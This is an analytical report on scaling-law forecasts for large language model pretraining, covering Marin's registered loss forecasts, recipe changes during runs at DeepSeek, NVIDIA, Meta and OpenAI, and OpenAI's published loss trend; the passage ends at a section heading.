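Marin then moved to mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. Its 129B model, with 16 billion active parameters, trained on a trillion tokens and used about as much compute as the largest Delphi run. Marin also changed the learning-rate schedule, lowering the rate steadily from early in the MoE's training, whereas Delphi lowered it only over the last 20%.

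The team registered a forecast loss of 2.252 when it launched the run (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). The final loss was slightly lower. Hall puts it within 1% of the forecast, so it must have been between about 2.23 and 2.25.

Hall also reports a theoretical 6.7-fold speedup over the dense Delphi recipe, of which the team achieved 3.6-fold on Google's TPU v4 chips. The larger figure is based on the amount of arithmetic, so it corresponds to the compute multiplier, while the smaller one also reflects how well the chips were used. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) lists communication and padding among the factors that reduce an MoE's advantage in practice. A forecaster needs the 6.7-fold figure if they know how many FLOPs a run will take, but the 3.6-fold figure if they know only how many chips a developer has and for how long.

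Because the two runs used the same compute, the multiplier can be used to estimate roughly how far off the forecast would have been if the team had reused the Delphi curve. In the refitted Chinchilla law, a dense model of Delphi's size and training length has a reducible loss of 0.22, and 6.7 times the compute would lower it by about 0.06, or 3% of the total loss. On the steep test curve from the earlier worked example, an error of that size would mean predicting 62.5% for a model that went on to score 83%. The forecast Marin registered for the new recipe missed the loss by less than 1%, which is the best support so far for the reply that developers can refit before launch.

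The team used Snowball to test a change in training length, training it on 5,000 tokens per active parameter, compared with about 63 for the 129B model. Dial reports that Snowball also finished within 1% of its target, even though the data mixture shifted and the sequences grew from about 8,000 to 65,000 tokens during the run. Snowball's result is harder to interpret because a shift in the mixture changes the text used to measure training loss. Its data also contained more code than the 129B model's, and code is easier to predict, so Dial warns that the two models' losses are not directly comparable.

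The improvement from one generation of Marin's recipe to the next was much larger than any of these errors. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that Snowball's base model beats the old 32B model on the tests that Marin published when it launched the 32B, using a tenth of the compute and a sixteenth of the active parameters. Some of that gap may come from problems in the 32B run. But a forecast for 1.2 × 10^23 FLOPs based on the older recipe would have predicted a much weaker model.

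### A thousand small runs to set the data mixture

The team had to settle the data for the 535B model before it could register a forecast. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes the process. The team started with 152 open datasets containing 25.25 trillion tokens. It removed 2.13 trillion tokens of duplicates, then another 14 billion tokens from documents that shared a 13-word sequence with a benchmark. One program sorted the remaining documents into 40 topics and another sorted them into five quality bands, making 200 buckets. A mixture is a list of 200 weights that set how often to sample from each bucket.

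The team trained just over 1,000 small models on different data mixtures and scored them on benchmarks. It then fitted a regression that predicts the scores from the mixture weights, and used it to guide the final mixture.

A thousand runs is about five for each of the 200 bucket weights. That may be enough to estimate each bucket's average contribution, but it is too few to measure separately how each of the 19,900 pairs of buckets interacts. For instance, if mathematics text helps only when the mixture also contains enough code, the regression could miss that interaction. The best mixture for small models may also differ from the best one for a large model, as Li, Gu and Zhang found when they fitted their capacity-based law.

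The team picked the mixture for its benchmark results, so it could reasonably have accepted a slightly worse loss on general text in exchange for better scores. If it did, a curve that predicts task scores from loss, fitted to an earlier Marin recipe, would underestimate the new model's scores.

### The 535B design and its ladder

Dial lists predictability among the goals of the 535B run. He thinks a registered forecast is meaningful only if the team launches an architecture that it trusts to scale predictably. For the same reason, the team stayed close to its two earlier MoE designs. Marin's record therefore comes from a developer that was willing to give up some possible gains for a reliable run. Dial's comparison implies that a company that needs the best model on the market has more reason to take risks, because a model built to be users' first choice is worth little unless it reaches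 the state of the art.

Even so, the design changed late. Wojdyla explains that the team first planned a model with 360 billion parameters, the largest that would fit on one rack of processors with the team's existing method. That method splits the weights across processors but gathers them again to compute each layer. The team switched to expert parallelism, in which each processor keeps its own experts and receives the tokens those experts need to process. This made room for 535 billion parameters, with the same 23 billion active.

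The change probably had little effect on the loss. If the extra size came entirely from more experts, so that each token used 8 of 384 instead of 8 of about 256, the Ling team's law for 10^22 FLOPs implies a compute gain of about 17%, which would lower the loss by less than 0.01.

The ladder came next. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch, describes four proxy sizes, from 1.6 billion to 27.7 billion parameters, which together took about 1% of the compute planned for the target. The team fitted their losses against compute. As with Delphi, the learning rate followed a rule:

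learning rate = 0.0876 × T^(−0.346) × h^(−0.345) × √B

T is the number of training tokens, h is the width of the network and B is the number of tokens per update. The formula gives the learning rate for the parameters that Adam trains. The optimizer that handles most of the matrices uses a rate 13/3 times as high. For the 535B model, with 18 trillion tokens, a width of 6,144 and 46.1 million tokens per update, the formula gives 0.00076.

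According to Huxiu, the ladder of small runs also showed abnormal gradients, after which the team added a penalty on large output scores. Dial traces the problem to a learned multiplier just before the output layer. The optimizer held the size of the output matrix constant, but the multiplier kept growing, and the scores grew with it.

Other faults were easy to miss in small runs. In about one run in ten, a faulty calculation on the new GPUs made the norm of the output layer's weights collapse roughly once every 10,000 updates. A proxy run of a few thousand updates would usually have ended without a collapse. The target run needed about 390,000 updates, so it would have had about 39 collapses if the fault had affected it.

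Another fault appeared only when the team raised the learning rate for a small model's token embeddings above its normal value. In a model trained with 9 × 10^18 FLOPs, the largest jump in the embeddings' gradient was 6 times the median at the normal rate, which seemed harmless. It was about 60 times the median when the rate was 1.2 times as high, and about 700 times the median when the rate was 1.4 times as high. A scaling law fitted to the losses would not have revealed this problem. The team changed how it trained the embeddings before launch.

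### Five changes after launch

Training ran from August 2026 to November 5. Dial marks five changes during the run: a new method of expert parallelism, an updated data mixture, a second phase of data, and two extensions of the sequence length, from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and then to 65,000.

The original expert-parallel method reserved a fixed amount of space for each expert, and Wojdyla reports that it dropped 3.4% of the assignments of tokens to experts. Each token has eight assignments per layer, so if the drops were independent, about 24% of tokens would lose at least one expert in any given layer, though the shared experts still processed them. The replacement, ragged all-to-all, can send groups of unequal size, so it needs no fixed limit. If the proxy runs in the ladder dropped tokens at a similar rate, the forecast already included the effect of the drops, and the switch would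 make the final model slightly better than predicted. If they dropped none, the forecast was slightly too optimistic for the first part of the run.

The data changes were partly foreseeable. According to Huxiu, the launch plan called for 18.75 trillion tokens, about 80% for pretraining and 20% for mid-training, so the team knew the mixture would change late in the run. The planned mid-training share was much larger than OLMo 2 7B's, which was about 1%.

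These changes make the training loss hard to compare over time, but Marin registered its forecast on the Paloma benchmark, whose text stays fixed. The longer sequences could still affect the comparison, because the model learned from them to use much more preceding text. Tokens per update stayed the same, so each update went from about 11,000 sequences to 700. If the team also measures Paloma loss on longer passages, the loss will fall partly because the model has more context for each prediction.

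The forecast did not allow for any of this. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) explains that the predicted score is based on runs 300 times smaller, and that it is meant as a "lower bound on performance" because the team would keep improving the model as it trained. The prediction is in the project's public log on GitHub, issue 8435.

A bound is a weaker test than a point forecast. Suppose the registered loss had been 2.00 and the model reached 1.95. That result would fit a scaling law that was exactly right and recipe changes that lowered the loss by 0.05, but it would also fit a law that predicted a loss 0.03 too low and changes that lowered it by 0.08. A loss above 2.00 would be more informative, since it would mean that the law had predicted too low a loss, the changes had raised the loss, or both.

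The changes could also raise the Paloma loss. The training data includes records of AI agents at work, code and scientific text. More of this data may improve the skills the team cares about while raising the loss on some of Paloma's ordinary prose. The forecast would then appear to have failed even if the model had become more useful. The mid-training curves in *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* cover one such change, but only for mathematical text.

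The early part of the run is easier to interpret because the team had less time to change anything. On September 3, about two weeks after launch, Hall wrote that the run was lining up with the predictions. That supports the ladder's extrapolation to a much larger model, though agreement early in a run is weaker evidence than agreement at the end.

### From a good loss forecast to a task score

Marin's registered forecasts held up well through a new architecture, a new schedule and much longer training. They are strong evidence that a recipe change doesn't ruin a loss forecast when the developer knows about the change and can fit new proxy runs. But they come from one careful team, and the three results with a stated error are all for runs of about 10^23 FLOPs. The 535B run used more than 20 times as much compute.

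Even a 1% error in the loss can matter. By the refitted Chinchilla law, at the scale of the largest Delphi model, it equals misjudging the compute by a factor of about 1.8. On the steep test curve from the worked example, a 1% error in a forecast of 2.252 would shift the score by about 8 points, and Delphi's 0.2% error would shift it by less than 2.

Marin's announced forecasts for its MoE runs cover only loss, so they don't test the loss-to-task curve where the recipe changed most. Sparse models recall facts and reason differently from dense ones at equal loss, and the 535B model's data mixture was chosen for benchmark performance. To test the curve, the team would have to register predicted scores on specific tests before launch, then compare them with the model's actual scores before and after its second phase of data. The first comparison would show whether the ladder can predict abilities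 under the launch recipe, and the second would show how much the later data changed them.

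## How often large runs keep the recipe they were forecast under

Marin started its 535B run with the recipe it had tested in small runs, then changed the recipe five times before the run finished. The complaint that target runs use a different recipe from their proxies can therefore mean two things. A developer may start the target run with a recipe the proxies never used, so the forecast is for a different model from the start. Or it may start with the proxies' recipe and change it during the run, so the forecast fits the early part of the run better than the finished model.

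The main evidence on both claims comes from developers' technical reports. Two of the most detailed recent reports are *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) are older but contain forecasts of task scores. OpenAI revealed much less about GPT-4.5. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, a news article on the release, lists the model's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Outsiders know about its training mostly from a recorded talk by OpenAI staff.

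The table below covers the first claim. "Not stated" means that the developer's account of its pretraining setup does not answer the question.

| Model | Proxies' architecture | Proxies' data | Published forecast of a task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026) | Smaller Nemotron 3 models, one with the same design | New datasets, tried out on a smaller model | Not stated |
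| Marin 535B (2026) | Same design, four sizes | Mixture chosen for launch | No, loss only |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | GPT-4's, with changes added one by one | Not stated | Not stated |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | Same design, up to 16B | Llama 3 mixture, plus Llama 2 models with older data | ARC-Challenge |
| GPT-4 (2023) | "Same methodology", no details | Withheld | Part of HumanEval |

Five of the six accounts give some information about the smaller models, but only Meta's and Marin's give enough to compare them with the target. Only the two oldest accounts include a forecast of a task score.

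Six models are too few to estimate a rate, and the sample is not random. Closed developers publish least, so it includes nothing on the current flagship models of Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Developers also write such reports about runs that succeeded, so a run abandoned for straying too far from its forecast would not appear. "Not stated" does not mean that a developer made no forecast. DeepSeek almost certainly ran smaller experiments before settling the design of its 1.6-trillion-parameter model.

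### GPT-4: an accurate forecast with a secret recipe

OpenAI made two forecasts for GPT-4. For the first, it fitted a power law with a floor to the final losses of smaller models:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here c is the irreducible loss and b is negative. The smaller models used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The held-out text was OpenAI's own codebase. The team made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using any partial results. *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes the forecast as highly accurate but shows the result only as a graph.

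The second forecast concerned the 164 programming problems of HumanEval. OpenAI extrapolated from models with at most one-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, using the law

−(average of log pass rate) = α/C^k

where the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. Because the law averages logarithms, problems that a model rarely solves count heavily. A model that always solves one problem and solves another once in a hundred tries has an average pass rate of about 50%, but its average logarithm corresponds to a rate of only 10%. A problem that a small model never solves would make the average infinite. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups, according to how difficult smaller models had found them.

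The report's graph shows the third-easiest group, about 25 problems, where the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI found that the forecasts were almost as accurate for the other groups, except the easiest, where GPT-4 scored below the forecast. The team had registered these forecasts before training finished, using only information from before it started, but outsiders saw them only afterwards. OpenAI also acknowledged in the report that some abilities were still hard to predict. On a test called Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was wise given the odds, scores had fallen with size among several earlier models, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

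OpenAI said it trained the smaller models used for the forecasts with the "same methodology" as GPT-4, but it withheld the architecture, the data and the training method. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether "same methodology" includes the data mixture and the tokenizer or only the optimizer and its tuning rules. The forecasts were accurate, which is indirect evidence that the recipe stayed much the same, since a drastic change would have made them noticeably wrong.

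A modest change in recipe might have gone unnoticed. Suppose that k is 0.1 and that the largest small model has a pass rate of 37% on this logarithmic average (both numbers are invented). With 1,000 times the compute, the law predicts 61%. If GPT-4's recipe had a compute multiplier of 3, it would score 64% instead. That difference is hard to see on a graph and could easily be mistaken for ordinary forecast error. So GPT-4 shows that a developer can forecast a coding score across a thousandfold gap in compute, but it is little evidence of how closely the target's recipe matched that of the small models.

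### Llama 3 405B: a curve fitted partly to Llama 2

Meta disclosed much more about Llama 3 405B, including that part of the forecast came from models trained with a different recipe. Its scaling-law runs used between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOPs, with models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters. The final training run used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, 3,800 times as much as the largest of these runs.

Before forecasting any scores, Meta used small runs to choose the final model's data mixture and size. It trained small models on several candidate mixtures, extrapolated how a large model would do on each, and then checked the chosen mixture with a bigger run. To choose the size, it extrapolated from the best small designs to the final run's compute, which implied a model of 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. Meta trained one of 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens, so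 the final model had nearly the balance of size and data that the forecast assumed.

Meta forecast scores on ARC-Challenge with the same two steps as the OLMo ladder. It fitted the first step, from compute to the loss on the correct answers, to the new small models alone. Small models don't reach the upper part of the S-shaped curve in the second step, so Meta added the older Llama 2 models to that fit. The largest Llama 2 model used about one-fiftieth of the target model's compute and roughly 76 times as much as the largest new small model.

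The Llama 2 models used a different data mixture and tokenizer from Llama 3. On a sample of English text, the Llama 2 tokenizer averaged 3.17 characters per token and the Llama 3 tokenizer averaged 3.94, so loss per token is measured over 24% more text for Llama 3. Meta's graph avoids this problem by plotting loss per character.

The change of data could still have shifted the curve. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty of forecasting multiple-choice scores to the probability that models assign to the wrong answers. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 30% gets the question right if the likeliest wrong answer has 25%, but not if it has 35%. Changing the training data could plausibly alter the wrong answers' probabilities without changing the loss on the correct ones. As with Marin's forecasts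 for Delphi, the recipe changed only in this second step of Meta's forecasts.

Meta calls the forecast "quite accurate" and says it only slightly underestimated the 405B model's final score, but it shows the error on a graph and gives no figure in the text. The error was likely to be small on this test, ARC-Challenge, because the largest model scored close to the maximum. After fine-tuning, the 8B, 70B and 405B models scored 83.4%, 94.8% and 96.9%. On an S-shaped curve that starts at 25%, an error in the loss moves a score of 97% by only about a sixth as much as a score at the midpoint. The forecast would therefore have looked good even if the switch from Llama 2's recipe had shifted the curve noticeably. The same shift would have been much more visible on a harder test such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which the fine-tuned 405B scored 51.1%.

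### How the 405B run departed from its proxies

Some settings differed between the small runs and the target from the start:

| Setting | Scaling-law runs | Llama 3 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Peak learning rate | 2 × 10^-4 to 4 × 10^-4 | 8 × 10^-5 |
| Warm-up | 2,000 updates | 8,000 updates |
| Learning rate at the end of the main schedule | 10% of the peak | 1% of the peak |
| Tokens per update | Fixed, between 250,000 and 4 million | 4 million, then 8 million, then 16 million |

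Under the usual rules, a larger model gets a lower peak learning rate and larger batches. The deeper decay changes the shape of the schedule, and it may have made the target model slightly better than the small runs implied.

During the run, Meta raised the share of non-English text to improve the model's multilingual ability and the share of mathematics to improve its reasoning. In the later stages, it added more recent web pages so that the model would know about more recent events. It also cut back on data that it had identified as lower quality only after the run began, so at least this last change was unplanned.

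In the first of two further stages, Meta lengthened the model's context from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in six steps, using about 800 billion tokens, or 5% of the total. It moved to the next length only when the model had fully recovered its scores on short texts and could find a hidden fact anywhere in a text of the current length. A proxy run can follow the same rule, but the rule doesn't fix in advance how many tokens each step will take.

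In the last stage, annealing, Meta lowered the learning rate to zero and gave more weight to its best data. It also averaged the parameters of several snapshots to produce the final model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* puts this stage at 40 million tokens, which would be fewer than three updates. The figure is probably a misprint for 40 billion, the amount Meta used in annealing experiments on its 8B model.

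Testing a training stage on a small model can still give a wrong forecast for a larger one. In one experiment, Meta added the training problems of two mathematics benchmarks to the annealing data. The 8B model's performance improved by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, but the 405B model's gains were negligible. Meta suggests that the larger model could already reason well enough without such practice. A developer who added the small model's gain to the forecast for the large one would have predicted a large improvement that did not occur. Meta left these problems out of the released models' annealing data.

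Meta made its forecast from models trained without the later data changes, and the finished model scored slightly higher than forecast. The published results don't show whether the forecast curves were a little too low or the data changes helped.

### Changes during the newer runs

The next table covers the second claim, that target runs change recipe before they finish.

| Model | Planned data stages | Context extension (tokens) | Optimizer or schedule changes | Unplanned events and changes |
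|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Records of AI agents at work added in mid-training | 4,000 to 1 million | Batch size grows; attention switches from dense to sparse | Loss spikes, rollbacks, a new routing method |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 15 trillion diverse tokens, then 5 trillion of higher quality | Up to 1 million | Learning rate falls over the last 5 trillion tokens | Training diverged |
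| Marin 535B | Pretraining, then mid-training | 4,000 to 65,000 | None among its five listed changes | New way of distributing experts, apparently unplanned |
| GPT-4.5 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Bug fixes and other changes |
| Llama 3 405B | Annealing on the best data | 8,000 to 128,000 | Batch size doubles twice | Weak data cut back; no repairs for instability |
| GPT-4 | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |

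None of the five models with any disclosure kept the same recipe throughout training. The developers of the four models whose data and context length are described changed both deliberately. All five runs also had seemingly unplanned events, ranging from a gradual decline in data quality to outright instability.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and trained on 33 trillion tokens. The smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. Both began with dense attention, which Marin's global layers also use. When the training sequences reached 64,000 tokens, DeepSeek switched to sparse attention, in which many layers compress the earlier text and select only the most relevant parts. The component that selects them had its own short warm-up stage. Flash used dense attention for its first trillion tokens, about 3% of its training,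 and Pro used it for longer. A scaling law fitted to small models that used only dense attention would therefore describe an architecture that the large model used for only the first part of its training.

The unplanned changes began with sudden spikes in the loss. DeepSeek's engineers could resume from an earlier snapshot, but the spikes returned. The engineers traced them to extreme values inside the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse. Under their remedy, Anticipatory Routing, the model processes tokens with its current parameters but sends them to the experts that slightly older parameters would have chosen. DeepSeek computes those choices in advance, when it fetches the data. When a monitoring program detects a spike, it triggers a short rollback, turns on Anticipatory Routing for a while and then returns to normal training.

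*DeepSeek-V4* reports that this is effective, but that the developers don't fully understand why. They also kept the values passing through part of each expert between −10 and 10 throughout both runs. According to DeepSeek, neither measure made the models worse. Anticipatory Routing adds about 20% to training time while it is active. If it had stayed on throughout a run with a fixed deadline, the model would have seen about 17% fewer tokens. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, that would raise the loss of a 70-billion-parameter model by less than 0.01. The actual effect was far smaller because Anticipatory Routing runs only after a spike.

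A published forecast of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores would have been an interesting test, because the differences from Flash's scores were uneven. On FACTS Parametric, a test of factual knowledge, the base model's score rose from 33.9% to 62.6%. On BBH, the collection of reasoning puzzles, it rose from 86.9% to 87.5%, and on a Chinese mathematics test it fell from 93.6% to 90.9%. The two runs had nearly the same recipe and differed about fourfold in compute.

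### NVIDIA's inherited recipe

NVIDIA came closest to reusing a known recipe. Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters (55 billion active), shares its architecture and most of its hyperparameters with the smaller Nemotron 3 Super. Ultra's two-phase data plan also has a precedent in the family's smallest model, which has 30 billion parameters. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes training that model first on a mixture that favours variety and then on one that favours quality. For Ultra, web pages fell from about 49% of the mixture to 38% when the second phase began.

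NVIDIA did add data that Super had not seen, and it tested some of the new datasets on partly trained versions of Nano. In one test, it took a snapshot of Nano after 14.9 trillion tokens and trained it for another 100 billion with legal texts included. The average score on LegalBench, a large set of legal tasks, rose from 64.6% to 74.7%. In another test, training on questions generated from Wikipedia articles raised the score on a multiple-choice version of the factual test SimpleQA from 40.2% to 50.2%.

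A third addition is more troublesome for forecasters. NVIDIA had other models write new questions and answers based on the training questions of many public benchmarks. In a test on another Nemotron checkpoint, this material raised the GPQA score by 11 points and the MMLU-Pro score by less than 2. As in the earlier worked example, such text can raise a score without much effect on general loss. A forecast that reused a loss-to-task curve from an earlier Nemotron model would therefore probably underestimate Ultra's GPQA score.

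NVIDIA's tests roughly indicate how large such gains might be, but only at Nano's scale. Ultra has about 18 times as many active parameters and may already have learned much of what the new data covers. Meta's annealing experiment shows that the gain can almost vanish.

Ultra also trained mostly with 4-bit numbers, which are faster but less precise than the usual 16-bit ones. To measure the effect on loss, NVIDIA started branches from the main run after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and trained each for 74 billion tokens at higher precision. The main run's loss was on average less than 0.4% higher than the branches'. NVIDIA had measured larger gaps in smaller models, so small 4-bit runs would have slightly overstated how much low precision would raise the target's loss. Even a 0.3% difference in loss is worth correcting for, because at the scale of the largest Delphi model it equals misjudging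 the compute by about a fifth.

These branches also helped NVIDIA investigate why training diverged, meaning that the loss began to rise instead of falling. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, a longer branch at higher precision, starting at 16 trillion tokens, diverged in much the same way. This rules out low precision as the cause, although the small runs might have suggested it.

At the end of pretraining, NVIDIA also made many averages of snapshots from different stretches of the run, tested them, and started the long-context stage from one with a good balance of knowledge, mathematics and code. A loss forecast for the last snapshot would not apply exactly to that version. A forecast of a test score could turn out too high or too low, because a developer that wants balance may accept a lower score on one test for a higher one on another.

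### GPT-4.5: a year of rehearsal, then repairs

OpenAI designed its preparations for GPT-4.5 to catch recipe changes that fail at scale, according to *Behind GPT-4.5* (Hamamoto, 2026), a company column written with the help of AI. The team started its scaling studies from GPT-4's configuration, which it knew to be stable, and added new features one at a time. Some gains that looked promising in small models disappeared or reversed in larger ones.

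This procedure can reveal a multiplier that changes with scale, but it works less well for changes whose gains overlap, as some of the transformer's improvements on the LSTM did. The early collaboration between the machine-learning and systems teams included a large trial six to nine months before launch. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the collaboration extended to the optimizer settings. Parts of the recipe therefore depended on the hardware that would run it, whose constraints would not have applied to a small model on a few processors.

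The team still ran into surprises after the year of preparation. Deciphr AI's summary quotes a staff member saying that the team almost always launches "with a lot of unresolved issues" and works on them during the run. More tellingly for forecasts, a speaker in the same summary recalled that one of the more surprising findings was how differently the things the team was working on had scaled. OpenAI has not published what these things were or how far they departed from expectations.

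The best-known repair fixed a bug in PyTorch, the software library OpenAI used to train GPT-4.5. The team had several unexplained symptoms and voted on the likely cause. The correct answer, a fault in a simple function that adds up numbers, got the fewest votes. Most users never trigger the faulty code, but GPT-4.5's training did, and fixing it resolved problems that had seemed unrelated.

Accounts differ on what the bug did. Weights & Biases describes errors that silently corrupted the results, which would mean that the loss forecast was too optimistic until the fix. In the talk, a staff member described a crash once every hundred or thousand steps. If the bug only caused crashes, it slowed the run but didn't affect what the model learned. It is also unclear how much of the "performance boost" that staff recalled after solving several problems was faster training and how much was better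 learning. Part of it was clearly speed, since they mentioned that the estimated time to completion had once been about two years. OpenAI gave no figures for the gains from any of its mid-run changes, so outsiders can't convert them into a forecast error.

### What a proxy run can rehearse

A developer can include a planned change in its proxy runs. To imitate Nemotron 3 Ultra's switch of data after 75% of training, a proxy trained on 20 billion tokens would switch after 15 billion. If the proxies go through every planned stage, the switch is part of the recipe they share, and a curve fitted to their final results includes its effect. The OLMo ladder's proxy runs did not include mid-training.

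Some planned changes are hard to reproduce in a small run. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's largest batches held 94.4 million tokens, enough for about 90 sequences of a million tokens each. A proxy run with a batch of 1 million tokens would fit only one such sequence in each update, so its training would be much noisier than the target's. If the developer shortened the sequences, the proxy would no longer test long-context training. In such cases, the developer may do better to test the last stages on a medium-sized model that has already finished the earlier ones, as NVIDIA did with Nano.

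Small test runs can't include a change that a developer makes in response to an unexpected problem or result in the final run, but not all such changes invalidate the forecast. Scaling-law forecasts are made on the assumption that training goes smoothly. When DeepSeek rolled back after a loss spike and changed the routing, it was trying to put the run back on the course it would have followed without the spike. If such a repair succeeds, the original forecast applies again, apart from the compute lost in the rollback. An improvement such as Meta's removal of weak data moves the model off the original curve, even when the run is stable.

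DeepSeek has since turned one unplanned repair into an automatic rule. It could include the rule in the proxy runs for its next model, but small models may never produce the spikes that trigger it. In that case, the proxy runs would have the same formal recipe as the large run but provide no evidence of how the rule affects it. A forecaster would have to estimate that effect from earlier large runs, by comparing their results with the developer's predictions at launch. Of the six developers' accounts here, only Marin's includes a numerical forecast with a public record of the changes that followed.

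## What the published loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic show

Outsiders who don't know a developer's next recipe can still make a forecast by plotting its past models against time and extending the line. Every model on the line had its own recipe, so the trend already includes the usual pace of improvement. The forecast will be accurate only if recipes keep improving at that pace. Until late 2026, outsiders could not check whether the leading companies' pretraining losses followed such a steady trend, because the companies kept those losses secret.

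### OpenAI's loss series

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models, which are the models after pretraining and before any further training. OpenAI measured them all on one fixed set of its own held-out code. According to Weights & Biases, OpenAI prefers such text to public benchmarks because large models have often already seen the benchmarks or close variants of them.

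According to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and loss has since fallen below 0.8. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

Cotra and Denain, of the evaluation group METR, plotted the 13 models by release date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. METR later put the speedup at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

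### How far the old trend would have missed

Suppose that at the end of 2025 someone had extended the first line to November 2026, nine months after the break. The forecast loss would have been too high by

0.75 × (0.156 − 0.022) = 0.10

If the loss at the break was 0.90, about that of OpenAI's 2025 model o3, the old trend gives 0.88 for November and the new one 0.78. The old trend's forecast is therefore about 13% too high, whereas Marin's registered forecasts for single runs missed by at most 1%. At the old rate, the extra progress would have taken four and a half years, and OpenAI would have reached 0.76 in 2032.

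The break looks smaller when measured from GPT-4.5. That very large model reached a loss of 0.876 in February 2025, and the models that followed it were worse at predicting code. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 only matched GPT-4.5. From GPT-4.5 to a loss of 0.76 in late 2026, loss falls by an average of just under 0.07 a year, about three times the old rate. A forecaster who tracked OpenAI's best loss to date would have made a smaller error than one who tracked each new release, but the error would still have been large.

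### Why the loss began to fall faster

The jump may have happened because OpenAI put several years of improvements into use at once. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that public information explains most of it. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, then described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 Astra followed five or six months later, which is enough time for another large training run, since these usually take three to four months. gw doesn't claim to have proved this explanation, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and thinks METR should have included it.

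In that case, a forecaster who extends the new line will also be wrong, because the loss should fall more slowly again once OpenAI has used up its postponed improvements.

Extra compute is another possible explanation. It is also part of gw's account, since a company that had held back its pretraining runs could have scaled them up quickly. OpenAI's series gives dates and losses but no compute, so outsiders can't separate the two explanations. Anthropic's experience suggests that a developer can make substantial progress without enormous runs. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOPs each, and many took far less. Meta had already used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs for Llama 3 405B in 2024.

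AI systems may also have sped up the research. The best outside evidence comes from Anthropic, not OpenAI, and concerns benchmark scores instead of loss. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR estimated that scores had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 and thought AI had probably driven much of the gain, but cited no decisive evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. If AI assistance is the main cause at OpenAI, the faster decline could continue or speed up further.

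Finally, the measurement may exaggerate the change. The philosopher Toby Ord's main objection is that recent models train with more emphasis on code, which would make their loss on code fall faster than their loss on other text. Earlier experiments on data mixtures show that this can happen. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) refused to compare models trained on different collections by their loss on one fixed dataset, and used test scores instead. They estimated that better data had contributed more than better models to pretraining progress from 2019 to 2025, although their runs used at most 10^19 FLOPs.

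Ivanov offers evidence against Ord's objection. He measured the losses of open-weight models on web pages, code and miscellaneous text, using three datasets of each kind, all written after the models' training cutoffs. The averages for the three kinds of text correlated strongly, and his main result hardly changed whichever kind he used. But individual datasets sometimes correlated less strongly, and OpenAI's held-out text is a single codebase. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape of the graph is an artefact, but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out set is small. The earlier doubt about a change of tokenizer applies to GPT-4o, which came long before the break.

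Cotra and Denain call for more data to interpret the series. Each model's training compute would be the most useful addition, and Raschka would like to see the same graph with compute on the horizontal axis. If the 2026 models fell on the line through the earlier ones in that graph, more compute would be enough to explain the break. If they fell below it, the recipe must have improved faster than before. Losses on ordinary prose would test Ord's objection.

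OpenAI could help most by publishing the forecasts it made before each run. Comparing the final result with two forecasts from small models, one using the previous recipe and one using the new recipe, would show how much of each fall in loss came from the change of recipe. The comparison would not show whether people or AI systems found the improvements.

### Anthropic's answer

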